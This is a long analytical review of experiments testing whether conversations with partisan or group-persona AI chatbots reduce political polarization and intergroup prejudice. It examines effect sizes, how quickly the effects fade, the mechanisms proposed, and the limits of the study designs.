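Giving a rating takes little effort, so the researchers also tested whether a chatbot makes people more willing to talk to a real opponent. They randomly assigned 1,069 Democrats and Republicans to talk for five minutes with either the revised chatbot, which represented the other party and discussed immigration, or the pet chatbot. Afterwards, everyone had to choose between talking to a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on death for three minutes, and then do what they had chosen.

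Sixty-seven per cent of those who had talked to the partisan chatbot chose the real conversation, compared with 61 per cent of the others. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with an increase of about one to twelve percentage points. The increase did not vary noticeably with participants' party or strength of partisanship.

The result is more convincing than most of the evidence for imagined contact, because participants in those studies usually only stated their intentions. It is also directly relevant to whether simulation could lead people to real contact. Participants may have been trying to please the researchers, but doing so required them to spend three minutes with a stranger from the other party.

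The alternative to the conversation was deliberately unpleasant, which limits what the percentages mean. Six in ten people who had only discussed cats and dogs also chose the conversation, and they may have done so more to avoid thinking about dying than to meet an opponent. In ordinary life the alternative is usually more enjoyable. A chatbot might lead a few more people to choose talking over something grim but have no effect when they could watch television instead. The difference between the groups is still a fair estimate of the chatbot's effect on this particular choice, since both faced the same alternative.

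The conversation participants were offered was also nearly identical in form to the one they had just finished. After five minutes of discussing politics by text with a bot, they had learned that such a chat was bearable, and might have been more willing to have another without feeling any differently about the other party. That would still be useful for getting people into online conversations, but it would help less with a public meeting or a dinner with the in-laws.

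The researchers recorded the choice but did not compare how the conversations went, so it is unclear whether a courteous chatbot leaves users disappointed by a real opponent. Real partners could rate each other after talking, and comparing the ratings for people who had and had not practised on the chatbot would settle this fairly cheaply.

### One week later

For the one-week study, the researchers recruited Democrats with fairly strong partisan identities and assigned them to talk for five minutes with either the revised Republican chatbot or the pet chatbot. The Republican chatbot raised warmth by 9.75 degrees (d = 0.46), so the immediate effect replicated in a larger sample with a conversation half as long.

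When the researchers asked again a week later, 924 of the 1,104 participants answered. The preregistered analysis, which adjusted for each person's initial warmth, found a remaining difference of 1.03 degrees between the groups (d = 0.05), which could easily be due to chance. Similar numbers of people dropped out of each group, and giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out changed the result very little, so dropout probably did not mask a lasting effect.

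About nine tenths of the gain had therefore disappeared in seven days. The effects of this kind of treatment normally fade. In their meta-analysis of 77 treatments for partisan animosity, summarised in MindBlog's *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), Holliday and colleagues found an average effect of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, which decayed within two weeks. In an experiment by Voelkel and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after two weeks. Compared with these results, the chatbot's effect was large at first but faded quickly.

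Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that some of the effect did last, and give two reasons. The first is that many Democrats rate Republicans at or very near zero, and an average handles such clustering badly. So the researchers replaced each rating with its rank among all the ratings, which means a move from 0 to 3 counts for a lot if hundreds of people are at 0. On this measure, 21 per cent of the immediate effect remained after a week, a statistically significant shift of about 2.4 percentile points. They had not preregistered this exact analysis, though it combines two that they had. They also reran their other warmth comparisons with ranks as a check, and only the one-week result changed from non-significant to significant.

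Their other reason is that the effect shows up twice. The researchers also followed up with participants in the three-group experiment after a week, and 543 responded. Pooling both follow-ups gives 1,467 people and an effect of d = 0.12 (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.23), or roughly 2.5 degrees. Among the more extreme half of partisans, the effect was d = 0.26. This would be encouraging, because extreme partisans are the people such programmes are most meant to reach.

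The pooled figure is probably too high. The three-group experiment didn't measure warmth before the chat, so the researchers could pool only the raw differences between groups a week later, without adjusting for starting warmth. In the one-week study, that adjustment cuts the difference from 0.11 to 0.05, apparently because the group that got the Republican chatbot happened to be slightly friendlier to begin with. Using 0.05 for that study would bring the pooled effect below 0.1. The researchers call the pooled analysis exploratory and the adjusted figure more conservative. They also calculate a 99 per cent probability that the effect is positive, but acknowledge that this restates the same data rather than adding evidence.

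The larger effect among extreme partisans is also uncertain. In the one-week study, a preregistered test of whether the effect grew with extremity was not significant. The pattern appears in both follow-ups, though, so it is worth testing again in a study large enough to detect it.

A lasting effect of 0.05 to 0.12 is small, but Lowe's average for real contact alone was 0.08, so five minutes with a chatbot might have nearly the same effect at a tiny fraction of the cost. The comparison favors the chatbot, because few of Lowe's experiments concerned political parties and several measured outcomes months later.

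Opinions about issues may last longer than feelings about people. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports an experiment with 811 people in which a chatbot persuaded participants to take more moderate positions on American support for Ukraine, and the change lasted at least a month. That chatbot tried to change minds with arguments. The partisan chatbots only explained a point of view, and the researchers asked how warm people felt afterwards, a feeling that a week of news and social media can easily reverse.

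### Information or good manners

Contact between real people seems to work mainly by making them less anxious and more empathetic, and less by teaching them about the other group. Lira Luttges and colleagues think simulated contact works mainly by teaching. On their account, a chatbot cannot judge anyone, so users can relax and take in what it tells them about the other party. Users learn that many Republicans want clean energy, for example, and think better of Republicans as a result.

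To support this, they had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, score all 4,012 conversations from the four studies that analysed chats. It scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on four qualities: how far the chatbot's information contradicted stereotypes of the group it represented, how specific that information was, and how empathetic and how friendly the chatbot was. The model scored each quality separately, without seeing its other scores, so that a good overall impression would not raise all four.

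The partisan chatbots averaged 2.83 for contradicting stereotypes, and the pet chatbots 1.33. No other quality showed such a large and consistent difference. The pet chatbots were, if anything, slightly more specific than the partisan ones. In the three-group experiment, the model also rated the pet chatbot more empathetic than the Republican one and about as friendly, but the Republican chatbot raised warmth by 12 degrees. This is the best evidence for the researchers' account, because empathy and friendliness cannot explain the Republican chatbot's advantage over a chatbot that was at least as empathetic and friendly. In the two later studies, after the researchers had rewritten the instructions, the partisan chatbot was rated higher on both qualities.

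The large difference in stereotypes is partly an artefact of the scoring. A chatbot that represents no social group gets a 1, and the pet chatbots represented none. The partisan chatbots would have scored higher unless they had stuck firmly to the stereotype. Their 2.83 is just under the middle of the scale, where a 3 means roughly equal amounts of stereotypical and surprising material. So the scores show that the partisan chatbots talked about partisans, with some surprises, and the pet chatbots did not.

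The main problem, which a better measure would not have fixed, is that the researchers did not vary the amount of surprising information. They randomly assigned people to a partisan chatbot or a pet chatbot, so the two groups' conversations differed in more than how surprising they were. The researchers acknowledge that statistics cannot separate the effect of the surprising content from the effect of the partisan chatbot when one hardly ever occurs without the other.

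The researchers could only look for a pattern within the partisan conversations. Among Democrats in the before-and-after study, those whose beliefs about Republicans became more accurate also warmed more. More surprising content was weakly associated with larger gains in accuracy, but the full path from surprising content to more accurate beliefs to greater warmth was not statistically significant. In an alternative analysis that measured how closely the chatbot kept to the topic of the belief questions, the path was barely significant for Democrats.

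Even a strong link between how much users learn and how friendly they become toward the other party would not show that the information caused the warmth. Curious, open-minded users might ask better questions, get more interesting answers and so learn more, while becoming friendlier because of the attitude they started with.

The account fits Republicans less well. They already had a fairly accurate picture of Democrats, and none of the steps in the proposed mechanism appeared for them, yet they still warmed by about 3.5 degrees. Something other than corrected beliefs must have been responsible, perhaps the chatbot's friendliness, the pleasure of being asked for their views or a wish to give the expected answer.

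One experiment did vary the chatbot's manners, and the more courteous version worked better. Hruschka and Appel (2026), in *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, had 1,035 Americans argue with a chatbot about one of four issues, such as gun regulation or aid to Ukraine, choosing the one on which each person felt most extreme. The chatbot always took the opposing side but did not claim to belong to any party. With some participants it was firm and direct. With others it hedged, acknowledged their points and asked questions about their views. A control group had a pleasant chat about firefighters.

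Participants then rated people who disagreed with them on that issue. Those who had talked to the chatbot that listened felt warmer toward these people than those who had talked to the firm one (by 0.55 standard deviations) or had the firefighter chat (by 0.23). They were also more willing than the firm chatbot's group to talk to a human who disagreed with them (0.29). Both chatbots made people's opinions less extreme by about the same amount, so in these experiments the change in opinions came from the arguments rather than from how the chatbot presented them.

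The firm chatbot left people colder towards their opponents than a chat about firefighters did, so an impolite chatbot can do harm even when its information is accurate. In the first experiment, a version that acknowledged other views but did not ask questions did no better than the firefighter chat on the feeling thermometer. Asking questions may therefore matter, although the difference between this version and the one that asked questions could be due to chance.

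The two papers don't strictly contradict each other. Hruschka and Appel's chatbot had no party and told participants nothing about what ordinary Republicans or Democrats believe, so it could hardly correct their picture of them. Perhaps manners determine whether people listen, and information about the group then has most of the effect. But Lira Luttges and colleagues' revised instructions specify much the same manners as those of the chatbot that listened, so the later results are not evidence that manners are unimportant.

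Their comparison with human conversation is also weaker than it looks. They argue that open political disagreement warmed relations with an AI but fails to do so between people, because politics makes human partners anxious and defensive. For the human side they cite Santoro and Broockman, who found no sign that their political calls made people more anxious than their other calls. Several experiments in which real partisans discussed politics did increase warmth, including the half-hour calls in Brazil. Participants with the partisan chatbot were also asked to find out what the other side thinks, so they were not really disagreeing. That task is much less stressful than defending one's own party to someone who opposes it.

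### How far the word "substitute" holds

To show that a chatbot can substitute for a real opponent, researchers would have to assign some people to each, have them talk about the same topic for the same length of time, and compare their attitudes afterwards. None of the five studies does this. The aversion study came closest, since the researchers had built a system that paired live partisans for a three-minute chat. But they used it to measure how much people wanted to avoid the chat, and most of what is known about the chat's effects comes from the transcripts. Hruschka and Appel list the lack of this comparison among the limits of their own work.

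Comparing separate papers is a poor substitute for such an experiment. The 9.75 degrees after a chatbot conversation is close to the 9 degrees after one of Santoro and Broockman's perfect-day calls, but those calls had a much tougher comparison group. The chatbot's effect might be smaller if the comparison were a chatbot with the same manners and no party. It might also be larger than the effect of talking to a human stranger who was tired, badly informed or rude.

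The studies also lack a condition that gives people the same facts about the other party without a persona. For example, a neutral assistant could explain that most Republicans say they care about the environment and answer questions about why. If this raised warmth as much as the Republican chatbot did, the effect would come from the information, and calling it contact would be misleading.

Existing results give a rough idea of what such a condition might do. Voelkel and colleagues' fact-correcting chatbot reduced animosity by 3.3 points. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, by Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, the AI had a long, personal conversation about undocumented immigrants instead of playing one. Compared with a similar conversation about smartphones, this reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations among 1,108 Americans. Both effects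 are smaller than the 0.46 to 0.6 that Lira Luttges and colleagues found right after the chat, so a persona may well add something. But the studies used different outcomes and groups, and only a direct comparison could show how much. Unlike the experiment in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, the five studies also don't separate the persona's party from its opinions.

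Lira Luttges and colleagues defend their conclusion mainly on practical grounds. They argue that real contact works but people will not accept it, so for most partisans the alternative to the chatbot is no contact at all. This is a good argument for using chatbots even if they are less effective than people. It is weaker for the typical participant in their own aversion study, who disliked the human partner only slightly more than the AI one. It is strongest for the minority who would go furthest to avoid a human opponent, but nobody has checked whether they gain as much from a chatbot as everyone else.

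A language model may misrepresent the party it speaks for, and both chatbots did take more extreme positions than real partisans. People's beliefs about the other party still became more accurate, because a chatbot can improve a user's beliefs as long as it is less wrong than the user. This helps when beliefs start out badly wrong, as Democrats' beliefs about Republicans did. Users who already have a fair idea of the other side have less to gain from an inaccurate chatbot and could be misled by it.

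The researchers acknowledge that the studies were narrow in scope. They covered two topics, environmental policy and immigration, and included only Americans who take online surveys for pay. These participants are used to following instructions and had agreed in advance to talk about whatever came up. A news app reader who could close the chat at any time might ask the Republican chatbot one hostile question and leave.

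The researchers respond to the fading of the effect by pointing out that people can repeat a chatbot conversation whenever they want, unlike a meeting. They imagine short chats built into news sites and social media, reaching millions of partisans who would never meet the other side in person. Whether this would help depends on how the effects of repeated conversations add up. If each one raises warmth by ten degrees and nine of them fade within a week, a weekly chat would leave people at best about one degree warmer per visit, and probably less as they got used to it. People would also have to keep choosing to talk to a representative of a party they dislike, and all five studies paid participants to do so.

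## Separating the chatbot's party label from what it says

A Republican chatbot may make Democrats like Republicans more because it speaks for Republicans, is polite, or agrees with Democrats more than they expected. Lira Luttges and colleagues could not separate these explanations because they compared partisan chatbots with chatbots that talked about pets. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues varied the chatbot's party and its opinion independently. A Democrat might talk to a Republican chatbot that shared their view on abortion, or a Democratic chatbot that rejected it.

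Party and opinion are hard to separate in conversations between people. On many American issues, party predicts opinion well, so a partner from the other party will usually also disagree. Researchers who pair real people also can't control how warm or patient each partner is.

### Two parties and two opinions

In September 2025 the researchers recruited 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans online. Participants first rated both parties on the feeling thermometer. Each then chose the political issue that mattered most to them, most often the economy, and wrote a few sentences about it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 condensed these into one sentence beginning "I believe", which the participant could correct. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the sentence and guessed how much Democrats and Republicans in general would agree.

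The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot that spoke for their own party or the other one, and that agreed or disagreed with what they had written. The chatbot stated its party and its stance in its first sentence. Each chat had at most four exchanges, and the researchers instructed every version of the chatbot to stay respectful.

The chatbot that shared both the participant's party and their opinion served as the baseline, because most everyday political conversation is between people who agree in both ways. The table shows how the other three conditions differed from it, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. Before the chat, participants rated their own party at 74 and the other at 27 on average, a gap of about 47.

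| Chatbot | Affective polarization | Warmth towards the other party | Warmth towards own party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other party, agreed | −5.29 | +4.27 | −1.03 |
| Other party, disagreed | −3.02 | +2.28 | −0.74 (not significant) |
| Own party, disagreed | −3.12 | +0.86 (not significant) | −2.28 |

The two agreeing chatbots provide the cleanest test of the party label, because their instructions differed only in the party. People felt 4.27 degrees warmer towards the other party when the chatbot was presented as a member of that party than when it was not, so the label has an effect beyond that of polite agreement.

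That gain is about 0.18 standard deviations, less than half the 0.46 that Lira Luttges and colleagues found immediately after the chat in their one-week study. A stricter comparison probably explains some of the difference, although the chatbots and samples also differed. Even 0.18 may be a slight overestimate, because a chat with a like-minded member of one's own party might itself make people more partisan, and no group talked about something other than politics.

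The label mattered much less when the chatbot disagreed. Disagreeing chatbots with either party label reduced affective polarization by almost the same amount, but in different ways. People who heard disagreement from their own side felt colder towards their own party but not reliably warmer towards the other, which narrows the thermometer gap without increasing goodwill between the parties. By contrast, most of the narrowing in the before-and-after study by Lira Luttges and colleagues came from greater warmth towards the other party.

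The effect of the disagreeing opponent is doubtful. About 37 per cent of the people who talked to it said it had mostly agreed with them, probably because it was courteous. When the researchers repeated the analysis using only participants who had correctly identified their chatbot's stance, the disagreeing opponent's effect on polarization fell to 1.81 points and was no longer statistically significant. Its effect on warmth fell from 2.28 to 0.72 degrees. The agreeing opponent's effect on polarization grew to 6.15 points.

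An opponent who clearly disagrees therefore seems to have little effect, and much of the original gain may have come from people who thought the opponent agreed with them. This second analysis is less reliable than the first because people who notice polite disagreement may be more attentive or more hostile than those who miss it, so the groups are no longer strictly comparable.

The researchers also added a passage to the disagreeing chatbots' instructions because GPT-4.1 tended to be too accommodating. In it, they explained that people exaggerate the differences between the parties, gave examples such as Republicans who accept that humans are changing the climate, and told the chatbot to correct this misperception. These chatbots therefore disagreed with participants while also telling them that the parties overlap, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of disagreement.

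Agreement from an opponent reduced polarization by 6.0 points in conversations about the economy and by 4.8 points on other issues, so the topic mattered less than it does in some conversations between humans. The reduction was larger among Democrats (6.7 points) than among Republicans (3.7). Disagreement from a member of one's own party had a clear effect only on Democrats.

At least four weeks later, the researchers invited everyone to a survey presented as unrelated, and 1,627 people responded. The extra warmth from talking to an opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them had shrunk to about half a degree, and the conditions no longer differed significantly in affective polarization. The only effect that lasted was among people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them, who still placed their party 3.9 points further from themselves on the issue.

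### Why surprise might matter

Kim and colleagues attribute the pattern to expectation violation. Someone who learns that a new neighbour is a Republican will guess his views on guns and taxes. They learn nothing new if the neighbour says what they expected, but if he says the opposite, they have to think about him as an individual, and may revise their idea of what Republicans believe or of how closely party and opinion go together.

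Kim and colleagues compared the two surprising chatbots (the agreeing opponent and the disagreeing member of one's own party) with the two predictable ones. The surprising chatbots reduced affective polarization by 2.7 points more and the perceived distance between the parties on the issue by 6.7 points more. The researchers had not preregistered this comparison, so it is weaker evidence.

Participants' feelings changed, but on average their own positions did not. After talking to an opponent who agreed with them, they thought the other party stood 11.3 points closer to them on the issue. Agreement may also have a drawback. Among people who discussed the economy, hearing an opponent agree made their own views slightly more extreme, perhaps because even the other side now seemed to share them.

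A simpler explanation fits the results nearly as well. People tend to like those who agree with them, so they may warm to an opposing party when its representative agrees with them and cool towards their own when its representative doesn't, whether or not they are surprised. Kim and colleagues mention a related idea, social balance theory, among the possible mechanisms, but they did not measure surprise directly. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tell some participants beforehand that many Republicans share their view. If surprise causes the warmth, these participants should warm less.

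The chatbot could also mislead participants. The researchers randomly assigned whether it agreed, so it might tell a Democrat that many Republicans shared their view even if this was false. Partisans usually exaggerate how far apart the parties are, so the chatbot may have made their beliefs more accurate on average, but the researchers did not check participants' guesses against opinion polls. A truthful public programme could offer this kind of agreement only on issues where it exists.

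### A partner too unusual to represent the group

A partner who surprises people may change what they think of the group, or they may decide that the partner is not a real example of it. Rothbart and John (1985) argued in *Social categorization and behavioral episodes* that contact changes stereotypes only if people encounter facts that contradict them and then generalise from the individual to the group.

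Rothbart's *Category-Exemplar Dynamics and Stereotype Change* explains why that second step often fails. People judge a group partly by the members who come to mind when they hear its name, and the more a member contradicts the stereotype, the less likely they are to come to mind. A Democrat who meets a Republican campaigning for gun control may remember him as an exception and still picture stereotypical Republicans when someone mentions the party.

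According to the mutual intergroup differentiation model, which Visintin and colleagues describe, contact improves attitudes toward a group only if people have the partner's group in mind or the partner seems typical of it. In a Dutch experiment from 1996, Van Oudenhoven and colleagues had participants work on a learning task with a Turkish partner. Participants liked the partner whether or not the experimenter drew attention to his nationality, but they thought better of Turks in general only if the experimenter had done so.

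A partisan chatbot easily meets the first of these conditions because it announces its party in its opening sentence, but typicality is harder to achieve. When Kim and colleagues asked how accurately the chatbot had represented its party's views, participants rated the predictable chatbots above the midpoint of the scale and the surprising ones below it. The chatbot that most improved feelings towards the other party was therefore one that participants considered a poor representative of it.

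Participants rated the whole party, not the chatbot, so some generalisation did occur. Kim and colleagues argue that doubts about whether the chatbot was representative would, if anything, make their estimates too low, since sceptical participants would engage less. That is reasonable for the day of the chat, but Rothbart's account concerns which members people think of afterwards. A month later, someone asked to rate Republicans would probably think of politicians and relatives, not an unusually agreeable chatbot. The disappearance of the effect fits this account, but it also fits ordinary forgetting.

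A persona could reduce the problem by being typical in most respects and surprising in one. A Republican chatbot might defend low taxes and gun rights at length before agreeing with a Democrat about the cost of medicines. Four exchanges on a single issue left little room for this. Participants who had talked to a surprising chatbot also trusted AI less afterwards than those in the baseline condition, and the drop was larger than after talking to a predictable opponent.

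### A research instrument

One result looks discouraging for anyone hoping that chatbots will lead people to real conversations. Kim and colleagues asked participants how willing they would be to discuss politics in future with the group their chatbot had represented. On a five-point scale, willingness was 0.63 points below the baseline after a chat with an agreeing opponent, 0.82 below after a disagreeing opponent, and only 0.23 below after a disagreeing member of the participant's own party.

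But people in the baseline condition were answering about their own party, which most people would rather talk to. The researchers asked this question only after the chat, so the result does not show that the chatbot made anyone less willing to talk to the other party. Asking everyone about the other party would have been a fairer test. When Lira Luttges and colleagues offered a real conversation with an opponent, slightly more people chose it after talking to a partisan chatbot than after talking about pets.

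Participants also found the conversations less satisfying than the baseline, by 0.28 points when an opposing-party chatbot agreed with them and by about 0.7 to 0.8 points when a chatbot of either party disagreed. This matters more outside an experiment, where users can end the conversation or choose their partner, and many would choose one who shares their party and opinions.

Kim and colleagues present their chatbot as a research instrument, not as a substitute for human conversation or a way of delivering a treatment. It lets them pair parties with opinions as they choose while holding most other features of the conversation steady. Later in the paper, though, they suggest that AI systems could reduce polarization by introducing surprising conversations, which comes close to proposing a treatment. Their evidence better supports using the chatbot for research. It helped them learn which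 features of a conversation matter, but its effects on warmth had disappeared by the follow-up.

### A chatbot with no party

Hruschka and Appel tested a chatbot that voiced the other side's views but had no party, name or personality. Participants knew it was an AI.

The version of the chatbot that listened made people feel warmer towards those who disagreed with them, even though it disagreed with them throughout. These participants also rated the character of people who disagreed with them, on traits such as selfishness, hypocrisy and intelligence, 0.31 standard deviations more kindly than the group that had chatted about firefighters.

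This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that a clearly disagreeing opponent had little effect. But they asked participants about whole parties, compared their chatbots with one that agreed, and did not tell the chatbots to ask questions. Asking questions may be part of what made Hruschka and Appel's listening version work.

Most of the goodwill applied only to the AI. People who had talked to the listening chatbot were far more willing to talk to the same AI again than those who had argued with the firm one (1.35 standard deviations), but only somewhat more willing to talk to a human who disagreed with them (0.29). Participants also copied the chatbot's manners during the chat, hedging and acknowledging its points more than the firefighter group did. When they later replied to another participant's opinion on a different topic, they were no more courteous than anyone else.

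Hruschka and Appel measured these outcomes immediately after the chat, so it is unknown whether any effects lasted. They also caution that less polarization is not always desirable. A chatbot that makes a racist position seem reasonable could reduce hostility but leave the people that position harms worse off.

*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026), a related experiment, found less benefit from a courteous style. In it, 527 Americans either argued with a chatbot or wrote an essay alone. Some defended their own opinion, and others had to defend the opposite one. Among those who argued with the chatbot, defending their own opinion narrowed the difference between their feelings towards the two sides more than defending the opposite one did (0.21 standard deviations). When people defended their own opinion, the chatbot supplied the opposing arguments, which may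 be easier to learn from than arguments people have to invent for a view they reject.

For people defending their own opinion, it made no significant difference whether the chatbot debated them or discussed the issue collaboratively. Collaboration helped only people defending the view opposite their own. Hruschka and Appel's firm chatbot may have been harsher than an ordinary debating opponent, since they instructed it to avoid language that signals openness.

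Overall, the AI conversations did no better than writing an essay alone. Among people defending their own view, the chatbot did better by 0.33, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Still, the result suggests that when studies compare a political chat with a chat about pets or firefighters, some of the benefit may come from thinking about the issue, with or without a partner.

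### Changing opinions without changing feelings

Arguments change people's positions more reliably than they change feelings about people who disagree. Johannes Walter's *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* reports two preregistered experiments that show this. In the first, a chatbot tried to persuade people that the United States should keep its support for Ukraine at the current level. A comparison chatbot discussed the same subject but tried to leave people confident in their existing opinion.

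After a chat of up to six minutes, participants who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were 0.39 points closer to the middle of a seven-point scale than the comparison group, an effect of about 0.42 standard deviations. They reported a better understanding of people with very different opinions, but they did not like those people more and were no more likely to think they shared their moral values.

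In the second experiment, on immigration, Walter compared chatting with a chatbot, chatting with a human opponent, and reading a page of the arguments that the chatbot and the human persuaders could use. Walter offered the human opponents a $1 bonus for moving participants towards the middle. Average positions moved towards the middle in all three groups, though the shift after talking to a human was not significant on its own. The differences between the groups were not significant either.

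The page of text worked at least as well as the chatbot, although participants enjoyed the chatbot more. Participants' belief that opponents share their moral values rose by 2.9 points out of 100 after the AI chat but did not rise reliably in the other groups. Feelings towards opponents improved only marginally.

The research platform required Walter to tell participants in advance if they would be talking to a human. Walter noticed that, before anyone had exchanged a message, those participants already differed from the others in their feelings towards opponents, in whether they thought opponents shared their moral values, and in their willingness to compromise. Expecting to talk to a person seems to have its own effect, which a conversation with a chatbot may lack.

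Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found a similar gap between opinions and respect. They ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, one on immigration and one on teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's position in one of four ways: a general message, a message tailored to the participant, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn interview that encouraged participants to find their own reasons to change. The messages were not attributed to any political group.

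Positions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points in every condition except the interview about immigration. Tailored messages and conversations had no clear advantage over one general message. The researchers also asked whether participants saw people who disagreed with them as reasonable and worthy of respect. Opinions on immigration became more moderate without any increase in respect. Respect rose only in the two conversational formats on schools. Argyle and colleagues suggest that this was because the AI's arguments about schools often appealed to tolerance, so it was partly arguing for respect.

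These results are roughly the reverse of those from the party experiment, in which feelings changed but positions did not. Perhaps people's feelings about a group depend on who seems to be speaking for it, while their positions depend on the arguments. If so, a persona would be useful for reducing hostility but largely unnecessary for persuasion. The comparison is loose, however, because Kim and colleagues asked about parties, while Walter and Argyle and colleagues asked about people with opposing opinions. A proper test would have two chatbots make the same persuasive arguments, one with a party label and one without.

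### Whether participants guessed the purpose

All of these researchers rely heavily on what participants say soon after a conversation, so their results may include demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want.

Kim and colleagues have a good defence against the possibility that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. All participants did what looked like the same task, so guessing that the study concerned polarization would not be enough to create differences between the groups. They would also have to guess which combination of party and opinion the researchers expected to work. This makes the design much less vulnerable to the problem than one that compares a political chat with an arcade game. Kim and colleagues also cite experiments by Mummolo and Peterson, in which telling participants the purpose of a study barely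 changed the results, and paying them to give the expected answer did not consistently change them.

Their defence is incomplete because a Republican who unexpectedly agrees with a Democrat gives a stronger hint about the study's purpose than one who disagrees, so people in different groups may have guessed differently. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out demand effects, and they treat the results straight after the chat as an upper limit on any lasting change.

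Walter argues that demand effects are unlikely to fully explain the persuasive chatbot's effect of 0.42 standard deviations, because they average about 0.13 in economic experiments, less than a third as much. This argument is weaker for feelings, where the agreeing opponent's effect of 0.18 is only slightly above 0.13. Walter also points out that participants could not easily tell which answer would look better, since both changing one's mind and holding firm can seem admirable.

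Hiding a study's purpose from participants provides a stronger check. Zhu and colleagues told participants that they were collecting data to train AI, and revealed the real aim only at the end. Walter ran the one-month follow-up under a different researcher name, with a new layout and added unrelated questions. Participants' positions on Ukraine were still more moderate than those of the comparison group. Kim and colleagues also presented their follow-up as unrelated, but the extra warmth towards the other party had disappeared. Either the warmth was real and faded, or some of the reported warmth was only politeness.

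Giving away money is a harder test than giving a rating. At the end of the second experiment, Walter gave participants a dollar and asked how much they would send to someone on the opposite side of the immigration debate. They sent 20 to 25 cents on average, whether they had talked to the chatbot, talked to a human or read the page of arguments.

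## Agents built from a group's own words, and ethnic avatars

A partisan chatbot portrays Republicans or Democrats based on its training data and instructions, without any actual party member deciding how they are portrayed. Hata and colleagues instead built an agent that represents three particular people, two of whom later checked what it had written. Other researchers have designed a Nigerian avatar and a simulated student with depression. In Afghanistan, an AI program chaired discussions between real members of rival ethnic groups.

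### Three students and a transcript

Hata and colleagues worked with Japanese and Chinese students in Japan, who often face a language barrier and misread each other's customs. The Japanese students were the ingroup. The researchers built their agent, GroupEnvoy, in four steps:

1. Three Chinese students each wrote a short self-introduction and described relevant experiences.
2. The three met online to plan how a fictional student dormitory could prevent conflicts between Japanese and Chinese residents. They drafted plans alone, brainstormed together, spent ten minutes looking at the problem from the Japanese side, and agreed on a joint plan.
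3. The researchers put the introductions, the plans and an anonymised transcript into the system prompt of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in the original Chinese. The model replied in Japanese.
4. They added rules to keep the replies close to this record. The agent had to flag any view it was inferring and make clear whether an opinion came from one student or all three. It could not endorse a Japanese proposal that contradicted the record.

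The researchers excluded applicants who had close Chinese friends, had lived in China or had formally studied Chinese. They assigned 18 Japanese students to six groups of three, and one student withdrew. Each group discussed the dormitory problem alone for half an hour, considered the Chinese students' views for another half hour, and then revised its plan. During the second half hour, three groups chatted with GroupEnvoy, with one member typing for everyone. The other three read and discussed a document containing the same material in Japanese, with the transcript summarised. The partisan chatbot studies had no such comparison group.

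### An agent or a document

Participants answered questionnaires before and after the session. All the scores in the table are averages on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Agent, before | Agent, after | Document, before | Document, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergroup anxiety | 5.30 | 4.13 | 4.40 | 4.06 |
| Perspective-taking | 2.54 | 4.06 | 3.81 | 4.63 |
| Attitude to Chinese students | 4.67 | 5.36 | 4.75 | 5.00 |
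| Attitude to Chinese people in general | 3.92 | 4.53 | 4.50 | 5.03 |
| Intention to have contact with Chinese students | 4.81 | 5.52 | 4.92 | 5.62 |

Both conditions improved, and neither improved significantly more than the other on any measure. Hata and colleagues note that anxiety and perspective-taking improved more with the agent, by a medium to large margin, and attribute the lack of significance to the small sample. But the students who used the agent started more anxious and ended level with the others. They also started lower on perspective-taking and were still behind at the end. People with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average the next time, even without an intervention, so the larger change does not show that the agent worked better.

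The effective sample is also smaller than 17 because the members of each group talked to each other throughout, so the experiment in effect compared three groups with three groups. No group did the task without learning the Chinese students' views, so even the improvement in both conditions could come from an hour of discussing peaceful coexistence, or from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

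In interviews, six of the nine students who had used the agent said they felt less anxious about contact, compared with two of the eight readers. One liked that an inappropriate remark could not hurt the agent's feelings. Two others said they could ask it questions that would have seemed intrusive in person. All nine felt they had cooperated with the agent, whereas most readers felt they had only consulted opinions and revised their plan.

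The agent also did some of the thinking that contact is supposed to make people do themselves. Three students stopped trying to see the problem from the Chinese side, one of them because "GroupEnvoy would handle that for me". Four felt that the agent took the initiative away from them by summarising the discussion. Others found it too accommodating, despite its instructions to disagree. Five of the readers could picture the Chinese students as distinct people, while five of the agent's users thought of them mainly as a group with a spokesman.

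Hata and colleagues conclude from the interviews that the agent made participants less reluctant to meet Chinese students but did not make them want to, while the document made several readers keener. They had intended the agent as preparation for real contact, and they warn that an agent with this effect could become a substitute for it. The warning is sensible, but their questionnaire does not support the contrast between the agent and the document, since intentions to have contact rose by 0.7 points in both conditions.

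The interviews also gave less evidence of generalisation than the ratings did. Average attitudes to Chinese people in general improved in both conditions, yet only two of the 17 students described such a change when asked. One said that international students come to Japan because they want to learn about it, which is not true of Chinese people in general. An agent built from international students' words may therefore mostly improve attitudes to international students.

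Two of the three Chinese students later reviewed the agent's 30 replies. One judged that 29 matched something they had said or would agree with, and the other judged that 28 did. The mistakes included mixing up the three students' biographies and adding content with no basis in the discussion. This is good evidence that the agent was faithful to its sources, and people portrayed by a chatbot rarely get to check it. But the two students saw the replies only after the sessions, too late to correct them, and the three students, aged 19 to 24, can speak only for themselves.

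### A Nigerian student on a phone screen

In *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact*, Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues planned a single character with a body, a voice and a nationality, whereas GroupEnvoy had no face and represented several people. The article, published in June 2025, contains no results because it is a Stage I registered report, a plan that the journal reviewed and accepted before there were any data.

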